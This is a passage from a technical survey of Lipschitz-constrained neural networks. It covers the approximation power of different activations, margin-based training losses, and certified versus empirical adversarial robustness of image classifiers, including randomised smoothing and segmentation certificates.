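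Adding layers does bring the network closer to |x|. Suppose each hidden layer has two neurons, and the positive and negative inputs form two rays pointing in opposite directions in a plane. A ReLU layer can project the negative ray onto a line at an angle θ to it and leave the positive ray unchanged. A large bias keeps the other neuron active on a bounded range of inputs. The projection turns the negative ray by θ and scales its length by cos θ. Nine hidden layers and the output layer can bring the rays together in ten steps of 18 degrees, which gives a slope of 1 for positive inputs and −0.61 for negative inputs. With 99 hidden layers, the slopes are 1 and −0.95. So under a spectral-norm limit, ReLU networks can approximate |x| but need many layers to do it well.

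### Activations that preserve the gradient

MaxMin, the activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, can compute |x| exactly with one hidden layer. The first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the output layer multiplies these two values by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds the results. Both layers have norm 1. The residual layers described earlier can also compute |x|, up to a sign change, since x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|.

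MaxMin is a special case of GroupSort, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts each group. Larger groups can reduce the number of layers needed, but they do not add expressive power in principle, because several MaxMin layers can sort a longer list by swapping neighbours.

Anil and colleagues measured these differences on pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1 and whose ideal critic is a cone with slope 1. Any 1-Lipschitz critic gives a lower bound on the distance, so higher bounds are better.

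| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cones suit sorting particularly well, but the pattern also appeared with image data. A ReLU critic with spectral normalisation estimated the distance between MNIST digits and the output of a GAN as 0.95. Switching to orthogonal matrices alone raised the estimate to 1.40, replacing ReLU with MaxMin alone raised it to 1.36, and making both changes raised it to 2.16. An activation that preserves gradients therefore helps more when the matrices preserve them too.

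Anil and colleagues also trained MNIST classifiers with orthogonal matrices and a Lipschitz bound of 10. The steepest slopes in the ReLU networks were nearer to 8, while those in the GroupSort networks were closer to the bound. Under tight bounds, up to about 10% of the ReLU neurons were active on every training image, so they preserved the gradient but acted as linear units.

### What the approximation theorems cover

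The question is whether networks that obey the norm bound can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded set of inputs. An ordinary universal approximation theorem does not settle this, because its construction may use weights that exceed the bound.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with one output can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function if their width and depth may grow. For Euclidean distances between inputs, each row of the first weight matrix must have Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix must add up to at most 1. The proof relies on the facts that a linear function can match the target function at any two points, and that a network can compute the maximum or minimum of two smaller networks by running them side by side and sorting their outputs. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass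 theorem then shows that combining such functions can approximate the target everywhere. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) studies how these networks represent piecewise linear functions.

Most practical networks limit spectral norms instead, and the proof does not apply to them because running two networks side by side stacks their first matrices, which can raise the spectral norm above 1. For example, stacking two copies of the 1 × 1 matrix (1) gives a matrix with spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral-norm limits can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though in their experiments they found no function that such networks failed to fit.

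Neumayer and colleagues take a different approach and let the network learn its activations. Each activation is a linear spline, a continuous function made of straight pieces, with slopes between −1 and 1. They prove that three pieces are enough. Networks with such splines can approximate anything that networks with the same norm limits and any other 1-Lipschitz activations can, as long as the activations act on each neuron separately. A more complicated activation can be broken up into a chain of three-piece splines, at the cost of extra layers. Under spectral-norm limits, spline networks can also reproduce MaxMin, because

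max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2,

and |x| is itself a spline with two pieces. They are therefore at least as expressive as GroupSort networks. Neumayer and colleagues could not show that they approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, however.

A positive result for Euclidean distances came from Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. Their networks use ReLU and residual layers like those of CPL, except that the factor in front of the subtracted term can be smaller. One such layer can sort a pair of numbers. They prove two theorems for networks with a single output:

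- With unlimited width and depth, the networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. But the theorem puts no limit on the norm of the first linear map and simply requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz. Existing implementations do limit that norm, so the theorem does not cover them.
- With d inputs, a width of d + 3 is enough if constrained linear maps sit between the residual layers. Here every part of the network has an explicit limit, and these limits guarantee that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

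The second construction keeps a copy of the input in d neurons and uses the other three as working memory. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The network computes these linear functions one at a time and updates a running minimum and a running maximum. For CIFAR-10 images it would need only 3,075 neurons per layer, but the number of layers grows with the number of linear functions. The theorem does not limit that number or show that gradient descent can find the weights.

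Less is known about networks with several outputs. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to this case only when distance, for both inputs and outputs, is the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. For Euclidean distance, Murari and colleagues show that their residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. The difficulty already appears when two outputs both equal x, because each has Lipschitz constant 1 but the pair has constant √2.

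A classifier can avoid this by using a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each score. The difference between two scores then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the certified radius is the winning score's lead over the runner-up divided by 2. Brau and colleagues show that the divisor would be √2 if the vector of all scores were 1-Lipschitz. Using separate networks therefore reduces the radius by at most about 29% for the same scores, regardless of the number of classes.

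### Rescaling a classifier's scores

A classifier's prediction depends only on which class scores highest. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this to argue that a Lipschitz bound does not reduce a classifier's expressive power. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has constant 1 and gives the highest score to the same class at every input, so it has the same accuracy and the same resistance to attacks. They concede that regression is different because the values themselves matter.

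The argument works even for ReLU networks with normalised layers. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm and adjusting the biases divides the output by the product bound without moving the decision boundary. For instance, |x| − 1 becomes |x|/2 − ½, and both are positive only outside the interval from −1 to 1.

Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the constraint did not stop it from memorising them. Another of their networks learned the distance to a Koch snowflake, a boundary with sharp corners at many scales.

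But rescaling does not improve a certificate. If a network with a Lipschitz constant of one million separates two classes by a score difference of 10, dividing its output by a million reduces that difference to 0.00001 and leaves the certified radius unchanged. In the example with the absolute value, the normalised network has a score of 1 at x = 3, which certifies a radius of 1, although the boundary is 2 away. The poor fit to |x| therefore reduces the certified radius but does not cause a classification error.

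Large certificates require large margins, which the usual loss can make difficult to achieve in training. Suppose a binary classifier is 1-Lipschitz and an image lies 0.5 from the nearest point of the decision boundary. Its score is at most 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of at most 62%. Cross-entropy penalises this prediction heavily even though it is correct. Multiplying the score by a temperature of 20 inside the loss raises the highest possible probability to 99.995%. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to leaving the temperature at 1. With a suitable temperature, one of their small 1-Lipschitz networks reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

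The temperature also involves a trade-off. At high temperatures, the loss favours classifying every training image correctly, even by a small margin, and the network needs more data to generalise. At low temperatures, training maximises the average margin and may misclassify a small cluster of images to do so. In the low-temperature limit, the classifier becomes a Wasserstein critic. Béthune and colleagues prove that there are pairs of non-overlapping classes for which every optimal critic misclassifies nearly half of the data.

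### Whether real classes leave room for margins

If two images from different classes are a distance 2r apart, no classifier can certify a radius above r for both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

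| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every case, the distance is more than twice the attack size. The test images are also far enough from training images of other classes.

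Yang and colleagues then prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier with radius r exists. For two classes, its score is

f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class)/(2r).

This function has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. It is at least 1 on the positive class and at most −1 on the negative class, so moving an input by less than r cannot change the sign.

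The result also holds for Euclidean distance, but the measurements guarantee less there. Two images that differ by 0.212 in one pixel are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance, which ensures a radius of only 0.106 for CIFAR-10. The actual Euclidean distances may be much larger.

A bigger limitation is that the formula needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, while training provides only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems to show this. The sign of one coordinate gives the label, but a small perturbation can flip that sign. The other coordinates determine the label robustly, through a function that could be almost anything. Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm learns a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm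 has an average robust accuracy below 51%. The example shows that separated classes do not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned, although real images are probably less unfavourable, since people recognise them robustly. Yang and colleagues themselves found that the training methods that produced the smoothest classifiers had large gaps between training and test accuracy.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

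A smooth function that fits the data may exist and still be too complicated for a network of a given size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound for n training examples with d-dimensional inputs. If a model with p parameters fits the labels better than their noise level, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p).

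Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and ε is how far the mean squared error falls below σ². The theorem assumes that the parameters are not enormous and that the model's output varies smoothly with them. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that a Lipschitz function of a random input is rarely far from its average. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

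The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of 1 and −1. A function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can rarely be near 1 on half of them and near −1 on the other half. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

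MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Leaving aside constants and the noise factor, a network with 470,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 10 to fit the training data below the noise level, and a network with a constant near 1 would need 47 million parameters. The bound is essentially the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training point, fits the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant and n(d + 1) parameters.

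This limit applies to penalties as much as to constrained layers, since it depends only on the finished function and the size of the model. It is also consistent with the rescaling argument, because a small 1-Lipschitz network can still memorise the labels, though only with small margins. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier gets every training label right with scores of magnitude at least m, dividing the scores by m and clipping them to [−1, 1] gives a function that fits the labels exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/m. For noisy labels, the law therefore limits m to about √(p/(nd)), again ignoring the noise factor.

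It is uncertain how far the law applies to real images. They vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that an effective dimension can replace d. For MNIST they assume a value between 15 and 150, so the law would require 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as in the billion-parameter LipNeXt model. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison with experiments highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured test accuracy under a different kind of perturbation. The law also requires noisy labels, because without noise even a small model might fit the data perfectly with a smooth function.

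Later work relaxed the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) obtains the same bound for distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) allow any bounded distribution but get only √(n/p), without the factor d. They also show that for some data, every function that fits needs a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), however large the model. For 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this limit hardly matters for images. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

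### Fitting a jump

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested how close networks come to the steepest slope their Lipschitz bound allows. They trained eight architectures, each with 4,200 to 5,000 parameters, to fit a function equal to x for x ≤ 0 and x + 1 for x > 0. No Lipschitz function can reproduce the jump at 0, so the best fit climbs there as steeply as the bound permits. They measured each architecture's steepest slope as a percentage of the bound, averaged over five runs.

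| Architecture | Bound 2 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 | Bound 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 96.8 | 80.1 | 68.9 | 32.5 |
| AOL | 96.2 | 65.9 | 46.5 | 15.4 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 98.7 | 75.1 | 48.9 | 14.6 |
| SLL | 97.5 | 77.6 | 50.0 | 15.7 |
| Sandwich | 97.5 | 84.3 | 60.2 | 16.4 |
| Lipschitz monotone network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 26.0 |
| BiLipNet | 100.0 | 98.0 | 58.9 | 6.8 |
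| BLNN | 100.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

At a Lipschitz bound of 2, all the architectures reach nearly the maximum slope it allows. At a bound of 50, every architecture except BLNN reaches less than a third of the maximum, and the Sandwich network reaches only about 8. Orthogonal layers do no better than spectral normalisation here, although they preserve gradients.

These percentages may reflect slow optimisation as much as limited expressiveness, so they do not show that the networks are unable to represent a steeper climb. Using the rest of the allowed slope would reduce the error only slightly, which gives a weak training signal. For a climb with slope s centred on the jump, the squared error integrated over all x is 1/(12(s − 1)), which is 0.012 at a slope of 8 and 0.002 at 50.

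Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's BLNN constrains the network as a whole rather than layer by layer. It trains a convex function and computes each output by solving an optimisation problem that involves this function. Two numbers then set the network's smallest and largest slope. The program solves the problem only approximately, which may explain the value of 100.2%.

The test suits BLNN in two ways. BLNN can represent only gradients of convex functions. For a single input, these are functions that never decrease, such as the jump function. BLNN's Lipschitz constant also tends to start near the allowed maximum. In 100 random initialisations with a limit of 64, most constants were close to 64 before training.

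To check that BLNN can also learn gentle slopes, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted the line y = x with a bound of 50. BLNN learned it easily, but the orthogonal, SLL and Sandwich networks still fluctuated slightly around the line after training converged. To reach a bound of 50, these three networks multiply the input by 50 and then pass it through 1-Lipschitz layers. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi suspect that this scaling creates many poor local minima. The fluctuations were worse at a bound of 1,000. A loose bound can therefore make training harder, even though it excludes fewer functions than a tight one.

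## Adversarial robustness of image classifiers

A layer construction or a penalty can bound a classifier's Lipschitz constant, but the bound protects a prediction only if training has made the highest class score exceed the second highest by a large enough margin.

### From a margin to a safe radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant at most L, and let the margin M be the highest score minus the second highest. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. To change the prediction, some other class has to catch up with the winner. The shortest move that achieves this lowers the winning score by M/2 and raises the runner-up's by M/2, and its length is √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. The prediction therefore cannot change while

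‖δ‖ < M/(√2·L).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the safe radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. Calculating it takes one forward pass.

Papers on Lipschitz classifiers usually report results at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), with pixel values between 0 and 1. To certify a prediction at these radii, a 1-Lipschitz network needs margins of 0.200, 0.399 and 0.599. A certified prediction is stable within the radius but may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both certified and correct.

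The Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks are too large to certify robustness usefully. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and drops to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, but it certifies a radius of 0.24.

A small Lipschitz constant alone does not guarantee a large certified radius. If the two highest scores of a 1-Lipschitz network differ by 0.01, the certified radius is only 0.007.

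### How the loss increases the margin

The simplest remedy is a hinge loss,

max(0, √2·L·ε − M),

where ε is the target radius and M is now the true class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a misclassified image. For ε = 108/255 and L = 1, an image with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.099. The loss reaches zero once the margin is large enough to certify the target radius.

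Prach and Lampert use a smoother version. They subtract an offset m from the true class's score, divide all scores by a temperature t, and multiply the resulting cross-entropy by t. For two classes this gives

t·log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches 0, the formula becomes a hinge loss with target m. A larger t also rewards margins beyond the target. For example, with m = 0.599 and a margin of 2, a small increase in the margin lowers the loss by 0.2 times that increase if t = 1, but by less than a millionth of it if t = 0.1. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher t improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unmodified images (clean accuracy). This t divides the scores, whereas the temperature used by Béthune and colleagues multiplies them, so the two have opposite effects.

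GloRo networks treat certification as classification by adding an extra class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. The network certifies an image exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score. If the two highest original scores are 1.0 and 0.5 and L = 1, the extra class scores 0.899 at ε = 72/255, so the network certifies the image. At ε = 108/255 the extra class scores 1.099, so the network does not certify it. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one. GloRo's layers are unconstrained, and L is computed from their weights. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising the margin or reducing L, so the loss is also a soft penalty on the product bound. EMMA, a later loss used for LiResNet and LipNeXt, adjusts the required margin for each image based on its closest competing class.

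Another approach adds a reward proportional to the margin. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that this wastes the network's limited capacity, because it rewards increasing a large margin as much as increasing a small one. A Lipschitz network cannot have large margins everywhere, and in their experiments no training image reached a margin above 2, even with a stronger reward.

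The logit annealing loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the true class's probability, computed after subtracting 2 from that class's score and dividing all scores by 0.75. With two classes, this factor is 0.53 at a margin of 0.5, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2.

Lai and colleagues trained the same small orthogonal network on CIFAR-10 once with plain cross-entropy and once with a logit annealing loss. Logit annealing lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9% but raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%. Both networks satisfied the same hard constraint, so the gain came entirely from the loss. The constraint guarantees the value of L but not the margin, so even a hard-constrained network relies on a soft objective for useful certificates.

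### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The leading Lipschitz classifiers are BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, and LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of both classifiers and some earlier networks. "Generated images" means that training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model, 4 million for BRONet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
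|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83M | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

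Generated images make the largest difference, raising BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at the smallest radius and 12 points at the largest. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters improves clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, enlarging the model from 256 to 512 million parameters adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the same radius.

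However, training data is limited, and Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which certified accuracy grew only logarithmically with the size of the training set, by about 5% for each doubling.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and accuracy is much lower. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for a radius of 36/255 and for a radius of 1:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (model for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (model for 1) | Certified at 1 |
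|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

With generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of a LipNeXt model more than twenty times its size. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet results for LipNeXt with generated images, so it is unclear how much combining the two would help.

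The training objective also affects clean accuracy. With the same architecture and Lipschitz bound, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for the small radius and 41.0% when trained for the large one.

Accuracy was still rising slowly with model size in these experiments. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, adding layers helped only up to a depth of 64.

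### The same architecture with constraints and with a penalty

These networks differ in too many ways to show whether hard constraints or soft penalties work better. In a more controlled test, Lai and colleagues kept the LiResNet architecture, the logit annealing loss and the generated images fixed, and changed only the convolutional layers in the main part of the network. One version leaves these layers unconstrained and penalises their estimated norms in the loss, while the others use layers that satisfy the bound by construction.

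| Layers | Number of layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 at 36/255 | CIFAR-10 at 108/255 | CIFAR-100 at 36/255 | CIFAR-100 at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 12 | 83M | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 27.6 |
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 27.8 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
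| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 27.5 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 | 26.9 |
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 26.3 |

The penalised layers do about as well as the best constrained ones. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the constrained BRO network is ahead by 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images, and at 108/255 on CIFAR-100 the penalised network is ahead by 0.4 points. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Cayley, Cholesky and LOT needed so much memory that Lai and colleagues had to give those networks fewer layers.

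On ImageNet, replacing penalised layers with BRO layers raised certified accuracy from 37.1% to 37.6% at 36/255 and from 18.8% to 19.6% at 108/255. The resulting BRONet still combines the two approaches, with eight BRO layers and six penalised ones.

Choosing a hard constraint over a soft penalty makes little difference on these benchmarks, as long as the penalty acts on the same bound that the certificate uses.

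### Accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on how well a network does against the worst possible attack. Running an actual attack gives an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed more often. The usual test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attack methods. Lai and colleagues ran it on a medium-sized BRONet with a clean accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
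|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 |

The network's true robust accuracy lies between the values in the two columns. At the largest radius, these differ by 22 percentage points, either because the certificate is too conservative or because AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples.

Adversarial training directly targets accuracy under attack but does not certify robustness. Each training step searches for a small change to each image that raises the loss, then updates the weights to classify the changed images correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten gradient steps for the search and, after each one, clips every pixel value to within 8/255 of the original. The search may miss the worst change, so a low training loss does not prove that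 the classifier will withstand other attacks.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255. They extrapolate that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of these no longer look like their original class. Matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

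Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that a later network did slightly better, with 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% clean accuracy. Bunzel also found that 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for the same limit had an average clean accuracy 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, 30 adversarially trained networks averaged 73.1% clean accuracy, well above the 57.0% of the largest LipNeXt.

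### Why different norms and radii do not compare

Adversarial training's 75% accuracy under attack and LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy do not show which is more robust, because they refer to different sets of perturbations, neither of which contains the other. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is √3072 · 8/255 = 1.74, about twelve times the radius of 36/255. But within that radius, an attacker can change a single number by 36/255, which exceeds the limit of 8/255 per number.

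A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8/255 to each number in the image, which requires a margin of 2.46 in a 1-Lipschitz network. As expected, the large BRONet trained without generated images keeps only 21.0% accuracy when AutoAttack may change each number by up to 8/255, compared with 68.8% at a limit of 2/255.

A Euclidean change of a given length, spread evenly, also alters each pixel value less in a larger image. A change of length 1 alters each value by 4.6/255 in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image and by 0.66/255 in a 224 × 224 colour image.

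Fairer comparisons use the same norm and similar radii. For a Euclidean radius of 0.5, Bunzel lists 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an average accuracy of 76.4% under AutoAttack. The largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424. For changes of up to 8/255 in each input value, Lai and colleagues quote certified accuracies of about 35% from 2023 work on methods designed for that norm, less than half of what adversarial training reaches under attack. Requiring a proof therefore still means accepting much lower robust accuracy, although part of the gap may come from attacks that nobody has found yet.

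### Gradient masking

Attack results are informative only if the attack is strong. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and a defence can make this gradient useless without moving the decision boundary away from the data, an effect called gradient masking.

A variation on the earlier steep function shows how a gradient penalty can cause it. Take training points at x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, and let the network compute

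f(x) = 100·ReLU(x − 0.045) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.055),

predicting label 1 when f(x) is above 0.5. The function is flat at both training points, so a penalty on the slopes there is zero. An attack that starts at x = 0 and follows the gradient never moves, and the point appears robust. But the decision boundary is at x = 0.05, and an attacker who may move by 0.1 only has to try x = 0.06. Random guessing also works, since a quarter of the allowed interval has the wrong label and ten guesses succeed 94% of the time.

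A certificate avoids this error. The function's Lipschitz constant is 100 and its value at x = 0 is 0.5 below the threshold, so the certified radius is 0.5/100 = 0.005. This is a valid lower bound on the true distance, which is ten times larger.

Large scores can also mask gradients. Multiplying all of ResNet-56's scores by 100 would change none of its predictions, but a margin of 10.2 would become 1,020. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of the other classes would round to 0, and so would the gradient of the cross-entropy. A penalty on the slopes of the probabilities can encourage this masking, because those slopes shrink as the scores grow.

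One warning sign is that an attack without access to gradients succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails. The automated testing framework in *Auto-ART* (2026) screens for this by comparing the results of both kinds of attack, with a threshold difference of 0.15. Starting the gradient search from a random point near the image also helps, as Bartoldson and colleagues do in training. In the example, a random start within 0.1 of x = 0 lands beyond the boundary a quarter of the time.

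Surviving a weak attack is therefore poor evidence that a network trained with a penalty on sampled slopes is robust. A penalty on the product bound avoids this problem if the designer reports certified accuracy. For instance, no attack within 36/255 can reduce the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of the penalised LiResNet in the controlled comparison below 78.1%, regardless of the network's gradients.

### Randomised smoothing

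Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate without restricting the network at all. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and predicts the class with the most votes. If p_A and p_B are the exact vote shares of the top two classes over all possible noise, the prediction cannot change within the radius

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64.

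Averaging over noise also gives a Lipschitz certificate, because it imposes a hard bound on the smoothed classifier even if the network itself is extremely steep. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that, for any network, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A network that splits the input space along a plane reaches this bound. At distance d from the plane, on the winning side, the winning class's vote share is Φ(d/σ), so Φ⁻¹ of the share is d/σ, which has slope 1/σ.

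A program can only estimate the vote shares. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true share is above 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 10,000 copies get the same label, the radius rises to 1.60. Hu and colleagues point out that smoothing typically needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. A certificate also has a small chance of being false, usually kept below 0.1%. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one pass, without sampling.

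Smoothing works with any architecture, including large pretrained networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best certified methods for Euclidean perturbations and mentions a recent hybrid of the two.

### Certificates for segmentation

The speed of Lipschitz certificates matters most when a network makes many predictions at once. A segmentation network, for example, assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built segmentation networks from Lipschitz-constrained layers and trained them on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

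Each pixel has its own margin and therefore a certified radius, M/(√2·L). Counting the pixels whose radius exceeds ε gives a valid but pessimistic count of the robust pixels, because it assumes that the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget against every pixel separately. The Lipschitz bound limits the combined change in all the scores, so an attacker can flip several pixels at once only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε².

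Suppose an image has four correctly classified pixels with radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.3. If each pixel is judged separately, only the last is safe, which certifies an accuracy of 25%. But flipping the first two pixels together uses 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 of the squared budget of 0.09, and flipping the third as well would bring the total to 0.14. The attacker can flip at most two pixels, so the certified accuracy rises to 50%.

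The program finds this number by sorting the radii and adding up their squares until the sum exceeds ε². The sorted list also shows how large an attack must be to cause a given amount of damage. For example, flipping three of the four pixels requires a perturbation of at least √0.14 ≈ 0.37. Massena and colleagues derive similar certificates for other measures, such as the share of a class's pixels that the network misses.

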